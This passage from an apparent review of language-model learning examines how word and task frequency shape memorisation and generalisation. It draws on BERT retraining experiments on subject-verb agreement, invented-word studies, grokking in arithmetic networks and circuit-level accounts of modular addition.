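| Noun frequency has no effect on agreement above about 100 occurrences | No, as most pairs of a rare noun and a verb would be missing | Yes, if 100 occurrences are enough to identify a noun's number | Yes, if rare nouns resemble common ones |
| Rarity lowers accuracy on passives but not on agreement | No, it should lower both | Yes, as only agreement has visible cues | Yes, if the cues determine which words count as similar |
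| "Wug" agrees with new verbs after five sentences | No | Yes | Yes |
| Words with the same count are easier after more training text | No | Yes, as identification improves | Yes, as there are more examples to compare |
| A common neighbour tips the choice for "pepulative" | No, as it has no record of the word | Not by itself | Yes, if votes depend on token frequency |

The noisy rule learner should be less accurate on passives of rarer verbs, even if its rule for forming passives is perfect. To apply the rule, it has to know whether a verb takes an object, and it can learn this only from sentences that contain the verb. Its accuracy on passives should stay flat across frequencies only if even the rarest verbs occurred often enough for it to learn this.

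Agreement errors caused by familiar sequences such as "sergeants have" fit a pure version of the noisy rule learner less well, because the model can identify "lieutenant" as singular and still choose the wrong verb. Either stored sequences compete with the rule, or the model sometimes treats the nearest noun as the subject, which the noisy rule learner allows.

Apart from "pepulative", the table's results do not distinguish a noisy rule from analogy, because both can produce a flat plot for agreement and handle new words. To separate them, researchers could hold a test word's own count fixed and change the count of a similar word. For example, removing most occurrences of "manipulativeness" from the corpus and retraining should make a model that uses token-based analogy less inclined to choose "pepulativeness", but should hardly affect a model that has learned a rule from many different words.

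## Training experiments that set how often a word or task appears

Common and rare words in an existing corpus differ in more than frequency. "Walk" and "lug" also differ in meaning, in the sentences around them and in how a tokeniser splits them, and any of these could explain a difference in accuracy. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing how often a word appears in the corpus and training again. If one model trains on ten sentences with "depicts" and another on ten thousand, researchers can give both the same test on that word, and the only difference is how often it appeared in training.

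This supports a causal claim about frequency, with two reservations. Two models can differ by chance because training starts from random parameters, though this matters less when the result is an average over many words. Ten thousand sentences also contain far more varied contexts than ten, so an experiment that adds sentences shows the effect of more examples rather than the effect of repetition.

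### Nouns and verbs that never met in training

Wei and colleagues, who proposed the ideal, item-specific and noisy rule learners, used this method to study subject-verb agreement. They trained BERT models with about 110 million parameters on English Wikipedia alone (2.3 billion tokens). They left out BooksCorpus, the other part of BERT's original training data, because it was no longer public and they needed exact counts.

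Before changing any frequencies, the researchers tested a model trained on the unaltered text. One test used 23,298 natural sentences from Wikipedia. These often contain clues other than the subject, such as the word "two", which shows that the verb should be plural. The researchers therefore also built grammatical but meaningless sentences, such as "The sheepdog of basic needs providers reviews a damaging effect". They combined 200 nouns and 336 verbs with 56 sentence frames, in the singular and the plural, to get about 7.5 million sentences in which only the subject shows the right verb form. One of the researchers tried 154 of these sentences and chose the right form in 153.

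The researchers hid the verb in each sentence and compared the probabilities that BERT gave to its two forms. They counted a subject and verb as seen if the two had occurred together in at least one training sentence. For comparison, they calculated how well a lookup method would do that always chose the verb form that had occurred more often with the subject. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

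| Method | Natural, seen | Natural, unseen | Nonsense, seen | Nonsense, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 22.9% | 50.0% | 41.2% | 50.0% |
| BERT | 3.3% | 8.8% | 15.6% | 17.6% |

The lookup method can only guess on unseen pairs, so it gets half of them wrong. BERT's error rate on nonsense sentences rises by two points. An item-specific learner could not keep the increase this small, but a learner that works by analogy could, by borrowing the verb forms that occurred with similar nouns.

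Unseen pairs tend to contain rarer words, so the two-point difference doesn't show that BERT relies partly on stored pairs. A fair comparison needs pairs whose verbs are equally common, which the retraining experiments provide.

### Sixty verbs at nine frequencies

With the unaltered corpus, BERT made fewer errors on verb forms that were more common, and on forms that were more common than their competitors. In nonsense sentences, it was wrong 2.2% of the time when the correct form was at least 16 times as frequent as the incorrect one, and 62.5% of the time when the reverse was true. The most extreme case is "long", which occurs 490 times as often as "longs", presumably because "long" is usually an adjective. BERT was wrong 98.5% of the time when the answer was "longs" and never when it was "long".

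These figures can't show whether BERT does badly on "longs" because "longs" is rare or because "long" is common, since these two conditions usually occur together. Wei and colleagues separated the two effects with two sets of retraining experiments. They chose 60 verbs, such as "depict" and "retain", whose singular and plural forms each occur at least 10,000 times in the corpus. They removed every sentence containing these verbs, then put back as many as each experiment required.

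In one set, they trained nine BERT models, with between 1 and 10,000 occurrences of each verb form. The singular and plural forms were always equally common, so neither had an advantage. The corpus size varied by less than 1%, and the models with the fewest and the most occurrences predicted hidden words in general almost equally well (59.91% and 59.96%). The table shows the error rates on nonsense sentences with the 60 verbs.

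| Occurrences of each verb form | Errors on unseen pairs | Errors on seen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% | 63.4% |
| 3 | 48.9% | 54.8% |
| 10 | 45.1% | 43.7% |
| 30 | 30.8% | 29.6% |
| 100 | 23.7% | 20.9% |
| 300 | 22.8% | 22.1% |
| 1,000 | 20.0% | 20.4% |
| 3,000 | 16.9% | 16.3% |
| 10,000 | 14.5% | 15.4% |

In the table, BERT is more accurate on verb forms that occur more often in training. When a form occurs only once, BERT does no better than guessing on unseen pairs. Most of the improvement comes between 10 and 100 occurrences.

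Whether the subject and verb ever occurred together makes little difference. For verbs with 10 or more occurrences, the error rates for seen and unseen pairs differ by at most about three points, and in two rows BERT does slightly better on unseen pairs. The high error rate on seen pairs in the top row comes from only 672 sentences, with at most a dozen combinations of noun and verb, so it means little. A noisy rule learner should produce this pattern, in which rare verbs cause more errors but new combinations of familiar words are no harder than old ones.

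In the other set of experiments, Wei and colleagues fixed the count of one form of each verb at either 100 or 1,000 and varied the count of the other form from 1 to 10,000. They varied the singular for half of the verbs and the plural for the other half, so a general preference for singular or plural verbs could not explain the results. BERT made more errors on the fixed-count form as the other form became more common.

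### Misread verbs and preferred verbs

If BERT is a noisy rule learner, its agreement errors should come from misclassifying a plural subject or verb as singular, or the reverse. Suppose it misclassifies 10% of subjects and, independently, 15% of verbs (invented figures). It will choose the wrong verb form when it misclassifies exactly one of the two, which happens 0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 22% of the time. If it misclassifies both, the errors cancel out.

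Wei and colleagues estimated the misreadings with two probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from the numbers inside a model. One probe used BERT's internal numbers at the position of the hidden verb to predict whether the sentence needed a singular or plural verb. The other used BERT's numbers for a visible verb, with the noun hidden, to predict whether that verb was singular or plural. The researchers tested each probe on words left out of its training.

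The subject probe was equally accurate however often the 60 verbs appeared. The verb probe was more accurate for more common verbs, and the combined error of the two probes was close to BERT's own error rate on agreement. So BERT's errors on rare verbs seem to come from misreading the verb rather than from a faulty agreement rule.

Making the competing form more frequent did not make the verb probe less accurate, but it caused BERT to make many more agreement errors. BERT still encoded the information that "longs", for example, is singular, but predicted "long" anyway. Wei and colleagues treat this preference for common forms as a sign of item-specific learning.

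Probes are indirect evidence, because a classifier may find information that the model never uses. The verb probe also measures how BERT represents a verb in the sentence, whereas the agreement test requires BERT to choose a missing verb. These abilities are related, but a model could be better at one than the other. Matching error rates also do not prove that the probes and BERT failed on the same sentences.

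### Nouns, verbs and the first hundred examples

In Wei and colleagues' nonsense sentences, verb frequency affected BERT's agreement, but BERT did no better with common subject nouns than with rare ones. The noun result is consistent with Yu and colleagues, who found that noun frequency made no difference to agreement in BERT, Transformer-XL or GPT-2.

Much of the contrast comes from the range of frequencies tested. All 200 nouns in Wei and colleagues' test occurred at least 100 times in the training data, and the rarest nouns in Yu and colleagues' study occurred about 100 times, while the verb frequencies started at one occurrence. On unseen pairs, the error rate for verbs fell by 26 points between 1 and 100 occurrences and by only 9 points between 100 and 10,000, so a study of verbs that started at 100 would have missed most of the effect.

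It would still have found those 9 points, which have no counterpart in nouns, possibly because nouns show their number more openly. Most plural nouns end in "-s", and words such as "this", "many" and "a" often precede a noun, so a model may need fewer examples of a noun than of a verb.

In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) added invented words to 16 million words of Wikipedia text. They used this text to train BabyBERTa, a small relative of BERT that normally has about 8 million parameters. Each invented word was a single new token and appeared between 0 and 100 times.

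They used some of these tokens as nouns with no plural ending, so the model had to infer their number from the rest of the sentence. Accuracy on subject-verb agreement was 62% for nouns absent from training and 78% for nouns that had appeared 25 times. When the researchers added the usual endings to the same tokens, accuracy was 83% even for nouns absent from training. A visible ending therefore helped more than 25 training sentences without one. Such endings can explain why frequency matters little for most English nouns, but not Yu and colleagues' result for Transformer-XL, which processes whole words. The most likely explanation for that result is that 100 occurrences were enough.

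Oba and colleagues also tested new nouns and new verbs under similar conditions. When the training sentences had the same structure as the test sentences but different words, the model gradually learned whether a new noun was singular or plural. It did not learn this for new verbs, even from 100 sentences. The two tests are not perfectly matched, because the model chose between verb forms ("are" or "is") for nouns and between subjects ("book" or "books") for verbs. With that caveat, the contrast between nouns and verbs appears in a second model, where the range of frequencies can't explain it.

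### New words and missing constructions

Researchers can also control which sentences a word appears in, which matters because a model could do well on a test sentence simply by having trained on it. Oba and colleagues compared three kinds of training sentence for each invented word:

- The sentence was identical to a correct test sentence, such as "wug has devoted herself".
- It had the same structure and different words, such as "wug is painting herself".
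- It had a different structure, and the model had to infer the relevant property, as in "wug judges her work", where "her" suggests that "herself" would also be right.

Identical sentences helped in all seven areas of grammar tested, though more slowly for reflexive pronouns, which can be further from the noun they refer to. Sentences with the same structure but different words helped in four of the seven. The third kind rarely helped.

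In one case, the researchers tried to show that an invented verb takes an object by using sentences such as "every lion hunts what no prey can wug", where "what" is the object of "wug" but the verb comes last. The more of these sentences the model was trained on, the worse it became at recognising that "some trees wugged the car" is better than "some trees wugged". It seems to have learned the wrong generalisation, that nothing follows "wug". A model can therefore generalise beyond its examples without learning the rule they were meant to teach.

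Oba and colleagues acknowledge that their model was tiny and trained on little text, which limits what the results can show. Its errors may also come from failing to classify words rather than from gaps in its grammar, since it handled agreement well when a new noun's ending showed its number.

Other experiments remove a grammatical construction from the training text. Misra and Mahowald (2024) trained models from scratch on text without one rare English pattern, in which "a" and an adjective come before a number and a plural noun, as in "a lovely three weeks". A model that had only memorised the sequences in its corpus would have no basis for accepting this phrase. They conclude that language models learn rare patterns from more common ones, such as "a few weeks", which also puts "a" before a plural noun. Leong and Linzen used filtered text to study the passive. Patil and colleagues used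 it to study a range of constructions and concluded that models can generalise from indirect evidence.

This conclusion seems to conflict with Oba and colleagues' results, but they tested new words in familiar constructions. When researchers filter out a construction, the model still gets plenty of training on each of its words and has to combine them in a new way. A noisy rule learner should do worse with new words, because it can't apply a rule to a word it can't classify.

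Filtering a corpus is also the closest equivalent in grammar research to deleting "24 times 18 is 432" from the training data and retraining. It has the same weakness, since the filter has to catch every form of what it is supposed to remove.

### The same number of appearances in different contexts

In Wei and colleagues' experiment, more frequent verbs also appeared in more kinds of sentence, so the effect of frequency may partly be an effect of variety. In an artificial language, researchers can vary frequency and variety separately. *Stats or Facts* (2025) introduced such a language, called the Small-Scale Data Model, and Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) explored a design of this kind in detail in *Facts in Stats*.

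Each training sequence in their experiments has 50 tokens. Two of them make up a fact, such as an invented country token followed later by its capital token, and the other 48 are filler from a vocabulary of three tokens. A template sets the two positions where the fact goes and the probabilities for which filler token follows which. There are 100 facts and 10 templates, and each fact appears in one to nine templates. The facts share the same training time in every version, so a fact appears about equally often whether it is in one template or nine.

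The researchers trained small transformers, with roughly 50,000 parameters if their layers have the usual proportions. They tested a model by giving it the first half of a sequence, which included the country, and having it write the second half. The model had to produce the right capital, put it in the right place and continue the filler correctly.

With templates from training, all the models eventually did this perfectly. Those that had met each fact in more templates usually took longer to learn the facts. With a fact in a template where it had never appeared, the results depended on variety:

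- Models that had met each fact in only one or two templates could fail to recall it in a new one, and in some versions further training did not help.
- If the templates differed in where the fact goes, these models were slow to learn the right place or never learned it.
- If the templates differed in their filler, long training made the models' filler worse.
- Models that had met the facts in many templates started more slowly but ended up better. When training was short, a medium amount of variety worked best.

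So the number of times a fact appears does not determine whether a model can use it. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models could hardly use facts learned from one fixed biography. A test with only familiar templates would have shown perfect accuracy at every level of variety.

Behnia and colleagues took the tables that convert between tokens and numbers from a model trained with high variety and put them into another model. The rest of that model could then learn to generalise from data with low variety, so the failures did not come from a lack of capacity. However, the language in the experiment is extremely simple. Real facts rarely consist of two single tokens, and real sentences are never as uniform as the filler.

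### Rare tasks made of common tokens

In all these experiments, the researchers varied the training for particular words or facts. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, varied how often an entire task appeared. They began with a mathematical model in which a network has to learn several tasks at once. Each task consists of features, and the network has room for N of them. The theory ranks the features by utility:

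utility of a feature = frequency of its task × amount that the feature contributes to the task

The best network of size N keeps the N features with the highest utility. Suppose a common task makes up 85% of the data and a rare one 15%, and in each task the features contribute 1, 1/4 and 1/9 (invented figures). Multiplying each contribution by the task's share of the data gives utilities of 0.85, 0.21 and 0.09 for the common task, and 0.15, 0.04 and 0.02 for the rare one. A network with room for two features uses both for the common task. It learns nothing about the rare task, although it could easily have learned it if trained on that task alone. A network with room for three also learns the main feature of the rare task.

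A rare but simple task can therefore take priority over a common but complicated one. Huang and colleagues also found this when they varied the complexity of the tasks. In their main simulations, with 32 tasks, the networks' losses closely matched the theory, and training up to ten times longer did not lower them.

The theory also describes how a small network fails. Each time the rare task appears, training moves the parameters a little towards it. The common task then moves them back. In the simplest case, with room for one feature, the progress left after G steps on the common task is about

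e^(−2ηG) × the original progress

where η is the size of each training step. With η = 0.001 and G = 1,000 (invented values), about 14% is left when the rare task next appears, and the network has to start almost from scratch. Huang and colleagues describe this as a cycle of updating and forgetting. A larger network has room to learn the common tasks nearly completely. Their errors then become small, so they hardly change the parameters any more, and what the network has learned about the rare task can build up.

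To test this, the researchers withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then presented many examples together, keeping its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks lost nearly all their progress between these batches, while wide ones kept much of it.

They then looked for the same pattern in language models with the OLMo design, in five sizes labelled 4M, 20M, 300M, 1B and 4B. The full parameter counts are about 7 million, 29 million, 371 million, 1.28 billion and 4.71 billion. They trained these models on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text and inserted examples of two new tasks. For each task, they picked 100 tokens at random from the vocabulary and gave each a secret value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens come before a third that shows whether the first has the smaller value, as in "address analyze pony", where "pony" means yes. In modular addition,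 the third token's value is the sum of the other two, starting again from 0 after 99.

Each task has 10,000 possible questions. The researchers used half for training and the other half for testing. They inserted training examples at rates ranging from one every ten batches to about 1,000 per batch. Over 50,000 batches, the lowest rate is enough to show each training question about once, and the highest about 10,000 times.

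Huang and colleagues show accuracy on unseen questions only as shades of colour on a chart, without figures. Guessing would give 50% on comparison and 1% on modular addition. Accuracy was high almost only for the larger models and the higher rates, and The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* describes the same pattern. On modular addition, only larger models at higher rates showed grokking. The models that succeeded on the withheld questions must have learned something about the order or the arithmetic of the secret values, because they could not have stored the answers.

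Spacing also mattered in these models. They learned less from 100 examples in every hundredth batch than from one example in every batch, although a count of occurrences would be the same for both.

The researchers also checked whether ordinary text disturbed the comparison task by measuring how similar the parameter changes it caused were to those that would improve the task. A similarity of 0 means the changes are unrelated, and 1 means they have the same direction. In the 1B model the similarity was almost exactly 0, varying by about 0.02. In the 20M model it averaged 0.10 and varied by about 0.09. A positive average would not by itself hurt the task, but variation this large between batches could easily outweigh the effect of a few task examples.

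The experiment supports the claim that model size and task frequency can partly substitute for each other. It gives weaker evidence that a small model could never learn a rare task. Huang and colleagues did not train the small language models for much longer than the large ones. They extrapolate from known scaling curves to the case of unlimited data, and accept that the curves may not hold that far. They also do not rule out that larger models learn more from each example.

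Huang and colleagues varied task frequency, the number of times that examples of a task appear in the corpus, which can differ greatly from token frequency. Their task is rare, but its tokens, such as "address" and "analyze", are common throughout the corpus, so inserting the task hardly changes their counts. Wei and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the verb forms are rare but the task, agreement, arises in almost every English sentence. Their models seemed to have the rule but made errors on the rare verbs, whereas Huang and colleagues' small models never acquired the rule.

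For "24 times 18", the equivalent of task frequency is how often the corpus contains multiplication of any two numbers. Counting occurrences of 24 does not measure this, because most of them are in dates, prices and page numbers. A small model might therefore fail equally on common and rare numbers because its corpus contains too little multiplication. This may be one reason Pythia models below 1 billion parameters do so badly at arithmetic, though Huang and colleagues did not test it.

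### Larger models that memorised

In Barron and White's experiments, the smallest network correctly answered the four sums and differences of 5 and 7 that were missing from training, while three larger networks got all four wrong. Huang and colleagues instead found that larger models did better on unseen questions. The table compares the designs.

| | Barron and White | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
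| Model size | about 1,500 to 10.6 million parameters | about 7 million to 4.7 billion parameters |
| Questions in each task | 200 | 10,000 |
| Questions missing from training | 4 | 5,000 |
| Other training text | none in the arithmetic experiment | up to 210 billion tokens |
| Better on unseen questions | the smallest model | larger models, at higher task frequencies |

Barron and White's largest network is about as big as Huang and colleagues' smallest, so a "larger model" in the first study would be a very small one in the second.

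The experiments also differ in what made learning difficult. Barron and White trained their networks on the same 196 questions thousands of times, with nothing else to learn. Every network could retain them, and all but the smallest had plenty of room to store them separately. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, examples were scarce and competed with billions of other tokens, so a model that couldn't retain them had nothing to generalise from. Extra capacity can make it easier to store answers in the first experiment and to retain enough examples to learn a rule in the second. On this reading, the two sets of results are compatible.

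Barron and White's broader conclusion, that the capacity to memorise may suppress generalisation, fits less well with two other results. Huang and colleagues' larger models could store all 5,000 training questions and still answered unseen ones. So did Du and colleagues' addition model.

There are also reasons to doubt the smallest network's success. Barron and White tested each network every 250 steps for 30,000 steps and reported its best result, chosen by a score that included the four missing questions. This gave the network about 120 chances to answer them correctly. A network that had reliably learned addition would not need repeated chances, and this one failed to add larger numbers.

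The larger networks' failure is harder to explain away, since they had the same number of chances. Barron and White repeated the experiment with equal regularisation and got the same pattern. They also trained the largest network for 1.5 million steps, and it still answered none of the missing questions correctly. The steps in that run were very small, starting at a tenth of the size in the network's main run and a ten-thousandth of the size in the smaller networks' runs, so training may have been too slow to move away from a memorised solution. But the two middle networks also failed, with the same settings as the smallest one.

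Another result fits Huang and colleagues' account of competition. When Barron and White trained the networks on arithmetic and capital cities together, the smallest network's accuracy fell from 100% to 31% on addition and to 39% on subtraction, and it no longer answered any of the missing questions. It lost most of its arithmetic even though it recalled only 2% of the capitals.

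## How stored examples and general procedures coexist inside a model

Barron and White's networks all answered every arithmetic question from training, and could be told apart only by their answers to four held-out questions. Looking inside a network can provide more evidence. Researchers can read its parameters, record the numbers that pass between its layers (its activations), and change some of them to see which ones the answer depends on. If they can trace the whole calculation, they know whether the network retrieved a stored answer or computed it, however common or rare the items were. The fullest accounts so far are of very small networks that do one kind of arithmetic.

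### Grokking on arithmetic tables

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with about 400,000 non-embedding parameters on tables of results, such as the quotient of every pair of numbers modulo 97. Each number was a separate symbol, so the network had no digits to work with. A network trained on half of the division table got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it did little better than guessing until about step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps to get nearly everything right.

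The delay depended on how much of the table the network trained on. When it trained on 25% to 30% of a table that combines permutations, removing one percentage point of the entries from training lengthened the time to generalise by 40% to 50%. With larger training sets, accuracy on seen and unseen questions rose more or less together. On some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, the network never generalised, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

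A test of token frequency would have been useless, as in Barron and White's experiment, because every number occurs about equally often in a random half of the table.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network does after it generalises. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model had roughly 230,000 parameters, estimated from its layer sizes. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it also answered nearly all the other pairs correctly.

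The network treats each number as an angle on a circle, adds the two angles, and finds the answer whose angle matches the total. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains modular addition with a clock face, on which five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. With 30° per hour, the calculation goes like this:

1. The token table gives the cosine and sine of each number's angle. For 9, at 270°, these are 0 and −1. For 5, at 150°, they are −0.87 and 0.50.
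2. The middle of the network combines them into the cosine and sine of the total angle:
   - cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.50 = 0.50
   - sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.50 = 0.87
3. The output layer gives every possible answer c the score cos(a + b − c) = cos(a + b) cos c + sin(a + b) sin c. The score is highest, at 1, when c has the same angle as the total.

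The values in step 2 belong to an angle of 60°, which is 2 o'clock. However, 1 and 3 o'clock score 0.87, almost as much as the right answer. The network therefore repeats the calculation on other circles, where the same numbers are spaced differently, and adds up the scores. The table shows the effect of adding a second circle with 150° per hour.

| Possible answer | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
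|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 12 or 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 7 or 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| 8 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The right answer now leads its nearest rival by 1.00 instead of 0.13. Nanda and colleagues' network uses five circles.

A probe alone could not show that the network uses these circles, so Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the calculation. Removing any one of the five circles from the network's output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five circles lowered it by 70%. The network therefore depends on this calculation, which works the same way for all 12,769 pairs, so it has a strict rule for its 113 numbers.

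Correct answers would not have been enough to identify this rule. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers found that changing the training settings could lead networks to learn the same task with different circuits, which are sets of parts that together produce some behaviour.

### Memory and rule in one network

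Once Nanda and colleagues knew which circles the rule uses, they went back through training and tested how well the network answered its training questions without them. During the first 1,400 passes, removing the circles made little difference because the network was relying on memorised answers. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the network was moving from memory to the rule, so it did worse and worse without the circles, although its ordinary loss hardly changed on either training or unseen questions. The memorised part shrank and accuracy on unseen questions jumped only between passes 9,400 and 14,000.

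For thousands of passes through its training questions, the network contained both memorised answers and a developing general procedure, but its accuracy reflected only the memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute the shift to the general procedure to weight decay, the penalty on large parameters, because the procedure needs smaller parameters than the memorised answers do. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. However, Power and colleagues' slowest run generalised without weight decay, so the penalty can't be the whole explanation.

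Networks can learn a rule without this delay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) linked the delay to the overall size of a network's parameters. They were able to produce grokking on images and language, and to remove it from arithmetic tasks.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) makes a bolder claim about the early phase, that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already present. It describes simple networks without attention, trained on modular addition data with so many wrong answers that the networks scored 0.40%. The researchers extracted the positions of the waves in each network's parameters and built an idealised network around them, which scored 95.8%. But the researchers themselves supplied the clean shape of the waves, so the result shows that the parameters held much of what the algorithm requires, but doesn't show that they held a working algorithm.

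### Similar transitions in pretraining

Pretraining differs from these experiments because a model is trained on most of its text only once and nobody holds out half of the questions. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) created their own split in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on about 200 million tokens of web text and tested them every 100 steps on minimal pairs from BLiMP. From each pair they took the short phrases that contain the contrast, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches", and counted the pair as exposed if either phrase occurred word for word in the training text.

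In three runs of the 60-million-parameter model, accuracy on exposed pairs usually reached 80% between 100 and 900 steps before accuracy on unexposed pairs did. The lag appeared in five kinds of sentence, and random splits of the same size did not reproduce it. These five are a narrow selection from BLiMP's 67. The researchers had excluded most of the others because the model learned them too early or never learned them well, and a sixth suitable kind showed no lag.

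The lag may come from word frequency rather than memorised phrases. A phrase is more likely to occur in the training text if its words are common, and a noisy rule learner would also handle common words sooner. The random splits don't control for this, because they mix common and rare words in both groups. The researchers also counted exposure over all 2,000 steps, so some phrases may have first occurred after accuracy passed 80%.

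Muckatira and colleagues also looked at attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens. As the models began to succeed on unexposed pairs, a few attention heads (separate units of this mechanism) drew more on the word that determines the correct form, such as the subject of a verb. We would expect this from a general procedure, but the researchers did not remove those heads to check whether the model needed them.

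In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) studied ten saved training stages of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. They counted a training passage as memorised when its loss became low and stayed low. Accuracy on related benchmark questions rose later, with a longer delay for harder material. During this delay, the routes different passages took through the experts became more alike. Li, Fan and Zhou interpret this as a shift from treating each passage separately to using shared procedures.

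Low loss is a poor sign of memorisation, though, because a model can reach low loss on a passage before it has trained on it, as Li, Fan and Zhou acknowledge. In that case, what they call memorisation is already generalisation in most of the senses used so far. Muckatira and colleagues point out that the OLMoE study fine-tuned each saved stage before testing it, so the delay may not come from pretraining alone. Something like grokking may well happen in pretraining, but neither study has shown a model that first relied on stored text and then replaced it with a rule.

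### Abilities that appear and then fade

Training can also run in the opposite direction. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) uses an invented language with 60 words in six categories. Each sentence has one word from each category, with five categories in a fixed order and the sixth either first or last. A model that guesses needs 35.4 bits to encode a sentence, while a model that has learned the grammar perfectly and memorised nothing needs log₂(2 × 10⁶) = 20.9 bits. If a model needs fewer than 20.9 bits for a training sentence, the difference counts as memorisation, as in Morris and colleagues' measure.

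The transformers had between roughly 2,000 and 200,000 parameters, assuming their layers have the usual proportions. At first, the loss on training sentences and on new sentences fell together towards 20.9 bits. The smallest model stayed there. The largest learned the grammar and then partly unlearned it as it memorised the training sentences. Over a million steps, its loss dropped below 20.9 bits on those sentences and rose well above 20.9 bits on new ones.

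After a model has learned the grammar, it can still lower its training loss by memorising particular sentences. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) points out that a final preference for memorising is unsurprising when it gives a lower loss, but the reason the general solution came first needs explaining. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* gives an answer for a different small transformer, in which the memorising and generalising parts are largely independent and the outcome depends on how fast each one learns, not on capacity. Song and Ye similarly describe a race between the two processes in modular division.

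In *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, Li and Sreedhar found that a language model with 11.5 million parameters, trained on text like simple children's stories, partly lost some abilities it had learned. In all five training runs, three of eight structural abilities peaked between steps 180 and 2,130 and then collapsed. Accuracy fell from 74% to 24% on ending sentences, from 87% to 66% on continuing after modal verbs such as "can", and from 89% to 64% on ordering adjectives. Most tests of word associations showed no such collapse.

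To locate the collapse in sentence endings, Li and Sreedhar transferred activations between the peak and final stages of each of two further runs. The first three layers accounted for about 38 percentage points in one run and 23 in the other, though the second result is statistically weak. They found one critical attention head in each run, but not the same one. Removing a head from a finished model could help on one test and hurt on another, which suggests that training had changed the head's function rather than simply damaging it.

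A model's score can fall without the model having lost a rule. Early in training, a model might do well at sentence endings because it predicts a full stop too readily, then lose that advantage as its predictions improve. Li and Sreedhar present their explanation as a hypothesis based on one small model. Still, testing only the finished model would not have shown that it did much better earlier in training.

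### Heuristics and trigonometry

Language models learn much more than addition, so they may not do arithmetic the way a network trained only on addition does. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama, solve arithmetic problems with a "bag of heuristics". On this account, individual neurons respond to narrow patterns in a problem and raise the scores of answers that fit. For example, one neuron responds when the result is between 4 and 6 and raises the scores of tokens such as "5" and "05".

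For example, a model could solve 24 + 18 using two neurons, neither of which stores the answer. One responds to sums in the forties and adds a point to the score of every number from 40 to 49. The other responds when the last digits are 4 and 8 and adds a point to every number ending in 2, so only 42 gets both points.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something closer to the clock in three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. These models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line, so the number has a size as well as several angles. In the model they examined most closely, layers 14 to 18 turn the helices of the two numbers into a helix for their sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into an answer. At some layers, a helix with only nine parameters fitted the activations better than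 a standard statistical summary with 27 dimensions.

This is good evidence that the models represent the sum on a helix, but weaker evidence about how they compute it, because a large enough collection of narrow patterns could produce the same helix. The two accounts may describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to all sums ending in 2 repeats its response every ten numbers, so it could be part of a calculation on a circle. In Nanda and colleagues' network, 433 of the 512 neurons were similarly specialised, each mainly following a single wave.

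Periodic patterns in a model's number representations don't prove that the model uses them to add. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that these patterns are universal among language models, but that a simple classifier can use them to separate numbers only with certain combinations of data, architecture, tokeniser and training method. The tokeniser also mattered when the researchers trained models from scratch on addition. When an answer took several tokens, the model had to compute each one as a sum modulo 1,000, and it developed circular representations. With one token per number, several strategies were possible, and the outcome depended on the optimiser.

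Heuristics and trigonometric addition both lie between a lookup table and an ideal rule, but they should produce different frequency effects.

| Procedure | What the model has to store | Frequency effect we would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | The answer to each pair of numbers | Accuracy rises with the number of times the pair occurs with its answer |
| Heuristics | Patterns shared by many pairs | Accuracy rises with practice on each pattern, so a rare number does well if it shares patterns with common ones |
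| Trigonometric addition | The position of each number, and one procedure for all of them | None, unless training has left rare numbers in the wrong position |

The exception in the last row makes a trigonometric model a noisy rule learner. On the clock, suppose 9 is a rare number and its angle is 20° too large. Adding 5 then gives 80° instead of 60°, which is closer to 3 o'clock than to 2, so the model answers 3 even though it added the angles correctly. Heuristics would tend to cause different errors. If the neuron for sums in the forties failed on 24 + 18, the model might answer 52, which has the right last digit but the wrong tens digit. The errors could therefore help distinguish the two procedures.

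The helix and clock accounts of addition don't explain how GPT-J multiplies. Razeghi and colleagues found that its largest gaps in accuracy between common and rare numbers were in multiplication. GPT-J could add by a fairly general procedure and still rely heavily on stored products to multiply.

### Memorised errors inside a general circuit

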